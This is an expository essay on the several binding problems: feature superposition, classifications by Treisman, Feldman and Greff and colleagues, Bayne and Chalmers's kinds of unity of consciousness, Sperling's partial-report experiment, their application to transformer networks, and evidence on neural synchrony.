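# The several binding problems and which of them bear on the unity of consciousness

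## What the binding problem is and why the name covers several problems

The binding problem is the problem of how a brain or machine represents which items belong together, and not just which items are present. The items may be features such as colours and shapes, the parts of an object, or the people in a story. Neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers all use the name but often mean different things by it.

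Suppose a system has four detectors, for red, blue, square and circle, and each outputs 1 if its feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 if it doesn't. Listed in that order, the outputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) for a red square alone and (0, 1, 0, 1) for a blue circle alone, so a scene containing both gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A red circle gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and a blue square gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so a scene containing both of these also gives (1, 1, 1, 1). No later stage of processing that receives only these four numbers can distinguish the two scenes.

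The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear, which such a code reduces to an "indiscriminate bag of features". The problem arises only with more than one object, since a lone red square is unambiguous. More detectors of the same kind don't help. With detectors for "left" and "right" added, a red square to the left of a blue circle switches on all six detectors, and so does a blue square to the left of a red circle. Position helps only if the system registers *red at the left*, which already ties one feature to another.

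One remedy is to have a detector for every combination, such as red-square or red-circle. This works for two colours and two shapes, which still need only four detectors. But five properties with ten possible values each need 50 detectors if each value has its own, and 100,000 if each combination does. Greff and colleagues also object that when networks learn features specific to each object, the resulting representations have no common format, which makes them hard to compare. For example, a red-square detector and a red-circle detector share nothing that marks both objects as red.

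This argument applies to only one format for storing features. A camera keeps the two scenes apart without difficulty, and evidence must settle whether any brain or network uses the format that causes the problem. The evidence on the brain is mixed. JohnMark Taylor presented brain-imaging work with Yaoda Xu at *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium held in May 2026. They studied the ventral pathway, the chain of visual areas that serves object recognition, and could read both colour and form from nearly every region. This is evidence against the old view that one area handles colour and another handles shape. But most regions held the two features independently and carried little information about particular combinations, so the difficulty remains even if the old view of the anatomy was wrong. People also make the mistakes one would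 expect from the argument. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, a 2026 paper, describes cases in which viewers see colours joined to the wrong movements.

### Where the problem came from

*Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999) traces the core of the problem to Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind can experience a world of objects only by relating the different things it experiences to one another. Kant called this synthesis. Gestalt psychologists later described the principles by which people see some parts of the visual field as belonging together, among them proximity, similarity and common movement. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tried to record the corresponding currents in the brain. But the Gestalt principles don't explain how a code made of separate features could represent the resulting groups.

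Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, raised that question. According to Greff and colleagues, he pointed out a simple form of the superposition problem in 1961. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* gives an extended version of his illustration, with six neurons and a choice of yellow or blue triangles and rectangles. Peter Milner in 1974 and von der Malsburg in 1981 brought the problem into neuroscience, and both proposed as a solution that neurons coding features of the same object fire in synchrony. In the example of the red square and blue circle, the detectors for red and square would fire at the same moments, and those for blue and circle at other moments. The timing would then show which color belongs to which shape, which (1, 1, 1, 1) does not.

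The psychologist Anne Treisman came to the binding problem through experiments on people. Her feature integration theory holds that attention joins features as a viewer attends to one place after another. When people have too little time to attend to each of several coloured shapes, they sometimes report the colour of one with the shape of another. In *The Binding Problem* (1996), Treisman lists attention, synchronized firing and cells tuned to combinations of features as possible mechanisms. Two years later she described the problem as one of selecting and integrating the separate features of objects "in the correct combinations".

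That definition does not mention consciousness. Revonsuo and Newman credit Francis Crick and Christof Koch with first explicitly linking binding to consciousness, in a 1990 paper. Crick and Koch proposed that an attentional mechanism binds the relevant neurons by synchronizing their spikes at about 40 cycles per second, and that consciousness serves, among other things, to present the results of the underlying computations. A single hypothesis about timing now had to explain both which features go together and what makes the result a conscious percept.

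Crick and Koch described the binding problem as the problem of how neurons in many areas temporarily become active as a unit. The philosopher John Searle objected that this was one possible approach to solving the binding problem, not the problem itself. Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, plausibly explains the dispute by saying that Searle had the unity of experience in mind, while Crick and Koch were writing about assemblies of neurons. If so, they disagreed less than it seemed.

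Neuroscientists ask how thousands of separate neurons that respond to parts of one stimulus come to represent one object. Cognitive scientists ask how the results of many independent modules become representations fit for perception, memory and action. Philosophers and consciousness researchers ask why objects appear as wholes in a single perceptual world. The shared name "binding problem" is understandable, because in each case information about one thing starts out scattered and something has to bring it together, but the problems differ in what counts as bringing it together.

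The word "problem" also changes meaning. Greff and colleagues observe that for brains, the binding problem is a gap in understanding, because brains bind information but nobody knows quite how. For artificial networks, they meant a limitation, since the networks of 2020 could not flexibly bind information spread across them. A better network would remove that limitation without explaining how brains bind information, let alone explaining experience.

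Human experiments rarely separate these questions. A person who reports a red circle that was never there has assigned a colour to the wrong shape and has also told the experimenter what the scene looked like to them, so the report is evidence on both. In the 1990s, John Smythies and Revonsuo distinguished the binding of a stimulus from the binding of an experience, but the ambiguity has persisted. The organisers of the 2026 symposium still warned that "there may be multiple binding problems" and said that researchers should establish when different subfields are referring to the same one.

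### Three ways of dividing the subject

Several authors have tried to classify the kinds of binding. Revonsuo takes three kinds from Treisman's 1996 paper, namely property binding, part binding and location binding. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman counted four problems in a 2013 review. Van der Velde and de Kamps (2015), in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, list them as coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding. They reject Feldman's conclusions about variable binding but call the division itself sensible. Greff and colleagues divide the problem for artificial networks into segregation, representation and composition, a scheme they say Treisman inspired.

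The table matches the three lists to the questions they address. A dash means that none of the categories just named is devoted to the question.

| Question | Treisman | Feldman's 2013 review | Greff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour goes with which shape? | Property binding | Visual feature binding | Representation |
| Where is each object? | Location binding | Visual feature binding | – |
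| Which pieces of the input make up one object? | Part binding | – | Segregation |
| Who or what fills which role? | – | Variable binding | Composition |
| How do separate processes yield one course of action? | – | Coordination | – |
| Why do we experience a single scene? | – | Subjective unity of perception | – |

The closest match is in the first row, where property binding and visual feature binding are both the problem of the red square and the blue circle. What Greff and colleagues call representation includes that problem but is broader, since their "objects" may be spoken words, memories, categories or goals. Besides correct pairing, they require that the information about each object stay separate from the rest and that all objects share a format that allows comparison.

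Part binding and segregation overlap less. Greff and colleagues use "segregation" to mean dividing raw input into meaningful entities. Part binding means correctly combining the parts of one thing, such as the wings and body of a butterfly. A system could separate the butterfly from the meadow behind it and still combine its wings and body incorrectly.

Variable binding is the assignment of items to roles. A system that records only "John, Mary, loves" can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Van der Velde and de Kamps say that such a system lacks the ability to answer questions about "who does what to whom", including for new sentences. Composition depends on the same ability, and Greff and colleagues compare the binding it needs to the binding of variables in a mathematical expression. They add that this binding must be flexible, because a network often has to work out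 which structure a task calls for.

The last two rows come from Feldman alone. He uses "coordination" so broadly that it applies to organisations. In an earlier draft, *The Binding Problem(s)* (2010), he remarks that a company takes unified actions although no person or small group in it completely understands what it does. His example of failure is the man who boarded a flight to Detroit with explosives at Christmas 2009 despite several warning signs. Public accounts of the case identified fourteen separate failures to integrate information. Feldman concludes that coherent behaviour does not require the unified perception that people subjectively experience. The analogy makes it plausible that action can be coherent without all the information meeting in one place. But it can't settle how human perception is unified, and it depends on the assumption that a company has no unified perception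 of its own.

In his draft, Feldman also ranks the problems by how much progress science had made on them. He thought visual feature binding was fairly well understood, and found the models of variable binding ingenious but not confirmed by experiment. He wrote that contemporary science had nothing to offer on subjective unity. Greff and colleagues mention only in a footnote that the term "binding problem" is also used in work on consciousness. Some philosophers would drop the problem of subjective unity altogether, because if the unity of consciousness is an illusion, as Daniel Dennett has argued, nothing remains to be bound. Revonsuo and Newman reasonably answer that someone would still have to explain the illusion.

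### Terms for networks and for consciousness

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which takes a numerical value, its activation, for a given input. The activations at one stage of processing form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that stage. In the small example (1, 1, 1, 1), each unit stood for one feature, but in large networks a feature more often corresponds to a pattern across many units.

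Most current language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, small square patches in an image) and keeps a separate vector for each token. Some vision models add a summary token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information about the whole image.

In a transformer, attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* to obtain a weight *a*ᵢⱼ, then uses the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, to compute a quantity that it adds to the vector of token *i*. The network computes new weights for every input, so the vector for one patch of a square can take in information from other patches of the same square, wherever they are. This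 operation is different from attention in Treisman's sense, which a person directs at a place.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), for example, uses a probe to predict whether two image patches belong to the same object. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

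A probe must also test how features are paired, because separate probes for red and for square would both succeed on (1, 1, 1, 1), where the pairing is lost. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) therefore separates information about binding from information about features, and reports that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects.

The most important distinction for consciousness is the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as seeing red. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Philosophers disagree about whether people can ever be in a state that is conscious in only one of these senses, but a test of whether a network can use or report the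 pairing of colour and shape is primarily a test of availability.

Most of the problems in the table also concern availability, or something that comes before it. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) classes the perceptual and cognitive binding problems as functional and treats phenomenal binding, the experience of things together, as a further problem. If that is right, a system might pair every colour with its shape and every name with its role even if its contents were poorly integrated or it experienced nothing. Which binding problems concern the unity of consciousness, and which could a system solve without it?

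## Representational unity and the other unities of consciousness

Philosophers use the phrase "unity of consciousness" for several relations, and which binding problems bear on that unity depends on which relation one means. In *The Phenomenal Field*, Tim Bayne (2010) distinguishes three of them using a scene he remembers from a Paris café, where a rumba was playing on the stereo and the bartender was mixing a mojito.

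Bayne's experiences of hearing the rumba and seeing the bartender had what he calls subject unity, because both belonged to him. They might also have had representational unity, which conscious states have "to the degree that their contents are integrated with each other". The content of a state is what it presents to the subject, such as music coming from a particular place. If Bayne had heard the rumba as coming from behind the bartender, the contents of the two experiences would have been integrated in a single spatial arrangement. But Bayne thinks that subject unity and representational unity leave something out. There was something it was like to hear the rumba and something it was like to see the bartender, and there was also something it was like to hear the rumba while seeing the bartender. He calls this joint character phenomenal unity.

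Any two experiences that a person has at the same time automatically have subject unity. The nature of this unity depends on what a subject is, and philosophers have variously identified subjects with souls, brains, psychological networks and whole organisms. For most of his book, Bayne counts each human animal as one subject, largely because this makes it easy to say where one subject ends and another begins.

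Representational and phenomenal unity are harder to tell apart because they usually occur together. If the rumba had seemed to come from nowhere in particular, what Bayne heard and what he saw would have been less well integrated, but he would still have heard the music while seeing the bartender. The opposite can happen across time. In another of Bayne's examples, at nine in the morning he forms the intention to book airline tickets at noon, and he later remembers having booked them. The intention and the memory fit together closely because both concern the same booking, but no single experience contains them both.

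### Unity of objects, of space and of the whole field

Bayne had already worked out a finer classification with the philosopher David Chalmers in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003). They call two conscious states objectually unified when the subject experiences them as directed at the same object, as with the redness and the rectangular shape of a book. The object need not exist, so a hallucinated red book qualifies. Two experiences can also have the same object without being objectually unified. For example, someone may see a car and hear its engine but, because of some oddity of the surroundings, hear the noise as coming from behind. Both experiences are of the car, but the person doesn't experience the noise as coming from it.

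Two states are spatially unified when they represent things as parts of one space, so that the subject can place a car near a tree and a siren further off. Objectual unity couldn't hold among all of a person's experiences, because the colour of the book and the shape of the car belong to different objects. Spatial unity couldn't either, because melancholy doesn't seem to be located anywhere.

Bayne and Chalmers therefore look for a relation that could hold between any two experiences, whatever they are about. They call two conscious states subsumptively unified when a single state of consciousness includes both. A pain in the shoulder and the sound of birdsong can be unified in this way even if they have nothing else in common. They distinguish this from what they call normative unity, which requires the contents of consciousness to be coherent or consistent. Subsumptive unity does not require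 the contents to fit together, which makes it very different from representational unity.

Each of these relations has two versions, because "conscious" can mean either access-conscious or phenomenally conscious.

| Relation | Access version | Phenomenal version |
|---|---|---|
| Objectual unity | The subject can report and use the presence of a red square, beyond that of red and that of a square | The subject experiences the redness and the squareness as aspects of one thing |
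| Spatial unity | The subject can report that the car is to the left of the tree | The subject experiences the car and the tree as being in the same space |
| Subsumptive unity | The conjunction of the two contents is available for report, reasoning and control | There is something it is like to have the two experiences together |

Bayne and Chalmers shorten the names in the last row to "access unity" and "phenomenal unity". They connect the two versions of objectual unity with two binding problems, one about using separate pieces of information together and one about experiencing them together.

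Access unity is the most exactly defined of the set. If state A has the content P and state B has the content Q, then A and B are access-unified if and only if the subject has access to the conjunction P∧Q. Someone who sees a book and feels a pain can usually report both at once, or look in the book for a remedy. They need not do either, because access unity requires only that the conjunction be available.

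### The layers of representational unity

At least on these definitions, access unity and phenomenal unity either hold between two states or don't, whereas representational unity comes in degrees and takes several forms. Bayne says that perception has layers of structure, with features bound into objects and objects into scenes. He gives further examples from the senses, thought and self-awareness. The table arranges his examples in five layers, in an order chosen for this report rather than taken from Bayne.

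| Layer | Example of integration | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Features into objects | The red goes with the square | The subject registers red and a square, but joins the red to a circle |
| Objects into scenes | The car is to the left of the tree | The subject registers the car and the tree, but not how they are placed |
| Integration across the senses | The engine noise comes from the visible car | The noise seems to come from somewhere else |
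| Consistent and connected thoughts | Several beliefs agree and concern one theme | Two beliefs contradict each other |
| Accurate awareness of one's own states | A person feels anxious and knows it | A person feels anxious but takes herself to be calm |

The first two layers give a subject different abilities. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the unity of consciousness gives the example of someone who is conscious of a computer screen and of a car in the driveway. If the person were not conscious of the two together, they could not say whether the car looks the same colour as an icon on the screen or is to the left of the screen. These comparisons would be impossible even if each object were represented with its own colour and shape in the right place.

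Integration across the senses, the third layer, overlaps with both of the layers above it. Perceiving an engine noise as coming from a visible car is feature binding with one feature heard and the others seen. If the noise seems to come from behind the perceiver, it isn't bound to the car, but it is still located in the same space as the car. Integration across the senses can therefore fail for the object while succeeding for the scene.

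According to Bayne, a consistent set of thoughts is more unified than an inconsistent one, and a consistent set with a common theme is more unified still. The common theme matters because consistency alone is a weak requirement. The thoughts that it is raining and that seven is a prime number are consistent, but only because they are unrelated. Bayne also assumes that thoughts have a phenomenal character of their own, as pains and sights do. Philosophers who reject this could still speak of integrated thoughts, but they would need to explain separately in what sense the thoughts are conscious.

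The last layer is representational unity, which Bayne suggests a creature has to the extent that it is accurately aware of its conscious states. Someone could therefore perceive a scene flawlessly and still have little representational unity, because they misrepresent their own experiences.

The layers don't combine into a single score, because Bayne gives no rule for weighing a wrongly placed colour against a contradiction between two beliefs. If one subject does at least as well as another on every layer, and better on one, it is reasonable to call the first more unified. But the definition doesn't rank two subjects if one binds colours and shapes perfectly but holds contradictory beliefs, while the other has consistent beliefs but binds colours and shapes badly. A claim that a system's contents are "poorly integrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which layer is deficient.

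### How P and Q can be accessible without their conjunction

Bayne and Chalmers argue that a subject can have access to P and access to Q without having access to both together. Their main evidence is the psychologist George Sperling's experiment with brief visual displays.

As they describe it, subjects see a grid of three rows of four letters, flashed for a fraction of a second. After the grid disappears, a tone signals which row to report. On average, subjects get 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row is signaled. Because they can't know the row in advance, this suggests that about 3.3 letters were available from each row, or 9.9 of the twelve. But subjects who have to report the whole grid get only 4.5 letters right.

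Let P be what the subject can report of the top row, and Q what the subject can report of the middle row. P and Q each contain about 3.3 letters, which is within the limit of 4.5, but their conjunction contains about 6.6, which exceeds it. The subject has access to P and access to Q, but apparently not to P∧Q. Bayne and Chalmers explain this by a bottleneck that can carry the contents of any one row but not of two rows at once.

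Sperling's original report, *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), differs in its details. Sperling tested five people and, in most of his experiments, flashed the displays for 50 milliseconds, not the 250 that Bayne and Chalmers give. His twelve-item grids contained numbers as well as letters. When the tone came immediately after the display, subjects had on average 9.1 of the twelve symbols available, or about three per row. The figure of 3.3 fits a condition in which the tone sounded 50 milliseconds *before* the display and subjects were 82 per cent correct. A subject who hears the tone first can attend to the right row when the display appears.

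The argument still holds after the correction. By Sperling's figures, two rows contain about six available symbols, but subjects asked to report the whole grid reported an average of 4.3. Sperling also tested displays of only two rows of four, and subjects who tried to report everything got about 4.4 of the eight items. The limit therefore seems to apply to two rows as well as three.

Bayne and Chalmers allow a rival reading, on which subjects have some internal access to the whole grid but lose it in the process of reporting. Sperling's measurements of forgetting give this reading some support. When he delayed the tone by one second, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, or about 4.6 of twelve symbols, close to what subjects managed when they reported the whole grid. Writing down a row of letters takes time, so subjects could lose access to a conjunction before they finished reporting it. Longer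 exposures of up to half a second didn't help subjects report more, which suggests that the limit lies in memory or report rather than in what the eye can take in. But these results can't decide between the two readings, because all of Sperling's measurements relied on subjects' reports.

Bayne and Chalmers are arguing against the claim that access-conscious states are *necessarily* access-unified, so they need only one possible counterexample. A machine could have two stores of four letters each and an output channel that carries four letters at a time. It could use either store to answer a question or guide an action, but never both stores together. This design is coherent, so Bayne and Chalmers don't need to decide whether human vision works that way.

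Access unity can also fail without phenomenal unity failing. Sperling notes that observers of brief displays of letter grids insist they saw more than they can remember afterwards. Perhaps they experience every letter in detail, or perhaps mostly vague patches. Bayne and Chalmers argue that in either case there is plausibly something it is like to see the whole grid, and that this includes what it is like to see each part. They see no reason to hold, as an opponent might, that each letter looks sharp while the grid as a whole looks hazy. They add that as long as their own description is coherent, access disunity alone does not establish phenomenal disunity.

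The experiment also separates access unity from representational unity, although Bayne and Chalmers don't use it for this. To do the task, subjects had to know which letters were in the top row, and Sperling counted a letter as correct only if they wrote it in the right position. So they must have represented the letters in each row as having places in one layout, even though they couldn't use the whole layout at once. On Bayne's definition, that is a fair amount of integration at the level of the scene.

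Other definitions would give a different result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) illustrates representational unity with Mary, a driver who sees a line of protesters while a song plays on the radio. She doesn't have to infer that she sees the one and hears the other, because she has the same direct access to the conjunction as to each part. By that test, Sperling's rows are poorly integrated. The entry calls states access-unified when their contents are accessible to the same "consuming systems", and the systems for speech and writing can access both rows. So the rows appear to be access-unified but not representationally unified on the encyclopedia's definitions, and the reverse on the definitions of Bayne and Chalmers (2003) and Bayne (2010). Anyone who claims that a system has one unity without the other therefore has to state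 which definitions they are using.

### Whether representational unity is the unity of consciousness

Some theorists have held that the unity of consciousness is wholly or largely the integration of its contents. The psychologist Bernard Baars held in 1993 that a person is conscious of only one content at a time, and that this content never contradicts itself. This fits his global workspace theory, in which the brain distributes one dominant, consistent content at a time widely among its specialised systems.

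Bayne replies that people often have conscious states that conflict. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer who has measured the lines judges them to be equal, but they still look unequal. Baars could answer that the look and the judgement take turns in consciousness, but this is hard to reconcile with the viewer's ability to stare at the lines and think "these look unequal, but they aren't". That thought also shows that conscious states can be inconsistent in one respect and well integrated in another, since the viewer connects the look and the judgement to the same lines. Bayne adds that even if unity required consistency, consistency would not be sufficient for it.

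The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thinks unity requires more than consistency. In a 1996 chapter, *Unity of consciousness and consciousness of unity*, he holds that the unity of consciousness consists partly in a person's beliefs forming "a unified conception of the world". Perfect unity, on his view, would also require a unified representation of that conception. His ideal combines the last two layers in the table, connected thoughts and accurate awareness of one's own states.

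Bayne is much more conciliatory towards Shoemaker. He agrees that representational unity is a viable notion of unity, and that it would be natural to call a subject with well-integrated conscious states more unified than a subject without them. But he wants a plausible, non-trivial claim about how the simultaneous experiences of a single subject *must* be related. Representational unity doesn't yield one, because a subject can have conscious states with very little integration. He grants that it may serve as an ideal towards which consciousness tends.

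This makes part of the dispute verbal. Shoemaker says what would make a consciousness more unified, while Bayne looks for a relation that every human consciousness has, and both could be right. The substantive question is whether experiences can be phenomenally unified while their contents are poorly integrated, and Bayne thinks they can. He asks readers to consider any experiences they are having, such as a sound, an emotion and a bodily sensation, and predicts that they will find these phenomenally unified however loosely the contents are related. He suspects that phenomenal unity also survives in clinical cases where integration breaks down.

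The everyday cases are more convincing because a healthy reader can at least check whether a twinge in the knee and a passing thought about lunch occur together, whereas the claim about a severely impaired patient rests on inference. Even so, the philosopher Christopher Hill reports that however hard he tries, he can't find an experience that encompasses all his others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that introspection may pass through a bottleneck, be unable to detect disunity, or unify experiences that were separate until the person attended to them. In that last case, Bayne's wager would succeed every time, so its success would be little evidence of unity.

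Whether phenomenal unity can occur without representational unity also depends on what counts as integration. Representationalists explain the character of an experience by its content, and many of them explain phenomenal unity the same way. Michael Tye, for example, holds that the things a person experiences together are unified because they enter into one encompassing content. On this view, the twinge and the thought about lunch are unified because a single content includes both. Someone who counts this as integration will deny that phenomenal unity ever occurs without any representational unity. But Bayne's examples of integration involve much more, such as a shared object, a shared space or a common theme, and the twinge and the thought have none of these. If integration requires something like this, the twinge and the thought are phenomenally unified but not representationally unified.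 If inclusion in one content is enough, they may be unified in both ways. Integration has the richer sense in all five layers.

David Rosenthal offers another conception, based on self-awareness. He says that the "so-called" unity of consciousness is our compelling sense that all our conscious states belong to a single subject, though he doubts that this sense is accurate. Bayne again objects that such a unity need not be universal, since many theorists deny that conscious creatures are always aware of their states as their own. A weaker version, inspired by Kant, requires only that the subject be able to ascribe the states to itself, but Bayne points out that young children and animals without language may lack that ability.

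Hill draws the more radical conclusion from the variety of proposals that people's intuitions about unity track several relations, including representational, access and attentional unity, which merely resemble one another. According to the encyclopedia, however, Hill argues only against particular accounts of a general unity relation, not against the possibility of one. Even if Hill is wrong about phenomenal unity, his view is a useful warning against treating evidence for one relation as evidence for all of them.

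### Applying the notion to artificial networks

Bayne defines representational unity as a relation between *conscious* states. If an artificial network has no conscious states, it trivially lacks representational unity, however well it organises information. A thermostat lacks it for the same reason. This does not show whether the network represents the red as belonging to the square, or the square and the circle as parts of one scene.

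The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more liberally. It considers a zombie duplicate of Mary, a being that functions exactly as she does but has no experiences, and says that access unity and representational unity apply to it in a coherent sense. According to the encyclopedia, these notions lose some of their philosophical importance without the link to experience but could still be useful in explanations. Bayne's definition excludes the zombie, which has no conscious states to unify.

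We can avoid confusion by using a second term, *representational integration*, for the same relation among contents whether or not the states carrying them are conscious. Mary and her zombie duplicate have equal representational integration, but on Bayne's definition only Mary has representational unity. The substantive question about a network is how much representational integration it has and at which layers, though a high degree of it wouldn't show that the network is conscious.

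Most of the layers apply to networks with little change. A network may represent features as belonging to an object, objects as spatially related, a sound as coming from something in an image, or two statements as consistent. The last layer needs rewording, because Bayne describes it as accurate awareness of one's own states of consciousness. For a network, we can ask instead whether it accurately represents its own internal states, conscious or not.

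Because the zombie shares all of Mary's functional organisation, what her states represent is a good guide to what its states represent. Researchers have no such guide for a network and have to argue from its activations and behaviour that a given state has a given content. It is also unclear which of the network's states to compare. Bayne can count subjects by counting human beings, but a network has no organism to count. Contents may be well integrated within the vector for one token and poorly integrated across the whole set of vectors, so a claim about integration has to specify which states it covers.

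A system can integrate features into objects without achieving the next layer of integration, which combines the objects into a scene. Suppose a system stores only one list for each object, {red, square} and {blue, circle}. These lists specify the square's colour, which the code (1, 1, 1, 1) could not, so they solve that problem of feature binding. But the lists are the same whether the square is to the left or right of the circle.

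## Segregation and combination

A system that stores the lists {red, square} and {blue, circle} has kept the features of the square apart from those of the circle, which is segregation. It has also made each group of features into a single item that later processes can use, which is combination. The two tasks usually occur together, but a system can do either one without the other.

"Combination" also has two meanings. In the functional sense, a system combines features when it forms one usable representation of the object that has them. In the phenomenal sense, someone combines features when they experience them as belonging to one object.

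### Smythies' two questions

In 1994 the neuropsychiatrist John Smythies distinguished "two quite different binding problems", which he labelled BP1 and BP2. BP1 is the problem of how the brain's networks come to represent one object in the world rather than separate shapes, colours and movements. Smythies supposed that some mechanism puts the right colour in the right shape and keeps the two moving together, and he saw no particular difficulty in this. BP2 is the problem of how the brain constructs the phenomenal object, meaning the object as someone experiences it.

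He was too confident about BP1. More than thirty years later, neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain pairs colours with shapes.

Revonsuo quotes the two definitions from separate works. BP2 comes from *Requiem for the identity theory*, in which Smythies argues against the view that conscious experiences are brain states. Someone who rejects that view has reason to treat BP2 as a separate question, since a full account of how the brain codes objects would leave out the objects as experienced. The distinction is useful even if experiencing a red square is a brain state, because the brain may also represent red squares unconsciously, and we would still want to know how the conscious state differs.

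It is uncertain who first called these questions the "segregation problem" and the "combination problem". Neither name appears in the passages Revonsuo quotes, and he introduces his own names, "stimulus-related binding" and "consciousness-related binding". Some later summaries present BP2 as Smythies' definition of "the combination problem", although the sentence they quote doesn't contain the term. *The Quantum Binding Problem in the Context of Associative Memory* (2016) uses both names but gives "combination" a purely functional meaning, and neither of its definitions mentions experience. It defines segregation as sorting the elements of an input so that they represent objects, and combination as determining which elements represent an object or a category.

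The names also fit Smythies' questions badly. BP1 contrasts a single object with a mere collection, so it already includes functional combination. Segregation has a phenomenal reading too, because people experience a square and a circle as two things.

| | Functional reading | Phenomenal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation | The system keeps the square's features apart from the circle's | The subject experiences the square and the circle as two things |
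| Combination | The system has one representation of the square that other processes can use | The subject experiences the square's colour and shape as one thing |

BP1 concerns both functional tasks, segregation and combination, while BP2 concerns the experienced object. Renaming BP1 "segregation" and BP2 "combination" leaves no name for functional combination. This makes it easy to assume that a system that has formed one usable representation of an object must also experience one object.

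### How the words shift in meaning

Many writers describing the binding problem switch from one reading to the other without saying so. In a 1989 passage that Revonsuo quotes, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio starts from the coherence of our *experience* of reality. He then says that features are bound into entities and entities into events, and asks how the brain achieves this integration from fragments. Even if a brain integrated the fragments well enough to guide behaviour, the coherence of experience would still need explaining. The abstract of *Interhemispheric Binding of Ambiguous Visual Motion* (2017) makes a similar switch. It says that the brain achieves "coherent perception" by integrating features, and it treats the binding problem as the question of how the brain integrates them.

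*Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems* (Jones, 2016) begins with a mixed question of this kind, asking how separate brain processes form unified, conscious percepts, and then divides it in two. The "easy problem" is how neural processes become unified, and the "hard problem" is how this yields unified perceptual consciousness. Jones thinks that existing theories have trouble with the easy problem and don't properly address the hard one. A functionalist may reply that a sufficiently good answer to the easy problem *is* an answer to the hard one. That could be right, but it is a substantive theory of consciousness, and using the word "binding" for both problems doesn't support it.

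Even the functional vocabulary varies. *Maximal Dependence Capturing as a Principle of Sensory Processing* (2022) distinguishes the binding problem from a "segmentation problem" of assigning features to the proper objects when there is ambiguity. Most writers discussed so far treat that assignment as the binding problem itself, or at least as its best-known case.

Greff and colleagues use "segregation" for the division of raw input into entities, including the binding needed to create a representation of each entity, so their term also covers part of combination. They compare segregation to instance segmentation, in which a computer-vision system marks out each object in an image. But they think segregation is harder, because what counts as an object depends on the context and the task, and even a tree, a hole or a river is difficult to define formally.

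"Combination problem" is also an established term in the debate over panpsychism, the view that some or all of the basic constituents of matter have very simple experiences. There it means the problem of how a large subject of experience, such as a person, could be made up of many small ones. William James posed the difficulty in 1890 by imagining twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. William Seager gave the problem its name in 1995. BP2 starts from brain processes, which need not have experiences of their own, so people who reject panpsychism face BP2 but not the panpsychist's problem.

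The Qualia Research Institute, an organisation that studies consciousness, conflates these problems in its wiki article *Binding Problem*, which gives "Boundary Problem" and "Combination Problem" as alternative names for the problem of explaining the apparent unity of consciousness. The boundary problem is better understood as the question of where an experience stops. A theory might explain why my experiences of red and of a square occur together, but not why the pain of the person next to me isn't part of the same experience.

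### Whether synchrony and attention only disambiguate

The philosopher Eric LaRock applies a distinction of this kind to synchronized firing and attention, the two best-known proposals about how the brain binds features. In *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness*, he argues that they might disambiguate an object's features, but that it is difficult to see how either could fully explain the unity of those features in visual consciousness.

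In the example of the red square and the blue circle, synchronized firing specifies which colour goes with which shape. But it does not by itself create a representation of a red square, because something has to use the timing. A later stage that reads all four detectors moment by moment would receive (1, 0, 1, 0) and then (0, 1, 0, 1), each of which unambiguously represents one object. Synchrony can therefore contribute to functional combination if the rest of the system can use it. The example does not resolve LaRock's doubt, which is about conscious unity.

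Synchrony alone may not always disambiguate either. Liat Goldfarb and Treisman pointed out a logical problem that arises when objects share some features but not others, such as a red square and a red circle. If the red detector has to fire in step with both shape detectors, the shape detectors must also fire in step with each other, and the two objects merge. The red detector could instead fire at every moment, so that a stage reading the detectors moment by moment would still find red with each shape. But a mechanism that looked for matching firing patterns would find none. Separate red detectors for separate places would also help, although much of the sorting would then depend on location.

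The experimental evidence on synchrony is mixed. *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* describes an experiment in which people tried to identify the orientation of a figure made of small patterned rings against a background of similar rings. The researchers varied the rings' contrast and density and gave the same images to a model made of coupled oscillators. People's accuracy and the model's synchrony depended on contrast and density in a similar way. This suggests that synchrony could separate a figure from its background, but the synchrony occurred in the model. In the 2017 experiment on ambiguous motion, binding across the two halves of the brain was accompanied by changes in slower, beta-range activity, but not by synchrony in the faster gamma range, which includes the 40 cycles per second that Crick and Koch had in mind. Alexander Thiele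 and Gene Stoner likewise found that neurons responding to two moving patterns were no more synchronized when the patterns were perceived as one.

An experiment by Revonsuo and others bears more directly on conscious unity. Eight people viewed an image that looks like random dots until the viewer fuses it correctly and sees a three-dimensional shape. Electrical activity at around 40 cycles per second increased between 500 and 300 milliseconds before people pressed a button to report the shape. But while they went on looking at the shape, the activity did not differ significantly from when they saw only dots. Revonsuo concludes that synchrony helps to construct the unified percept but does not constitute it.

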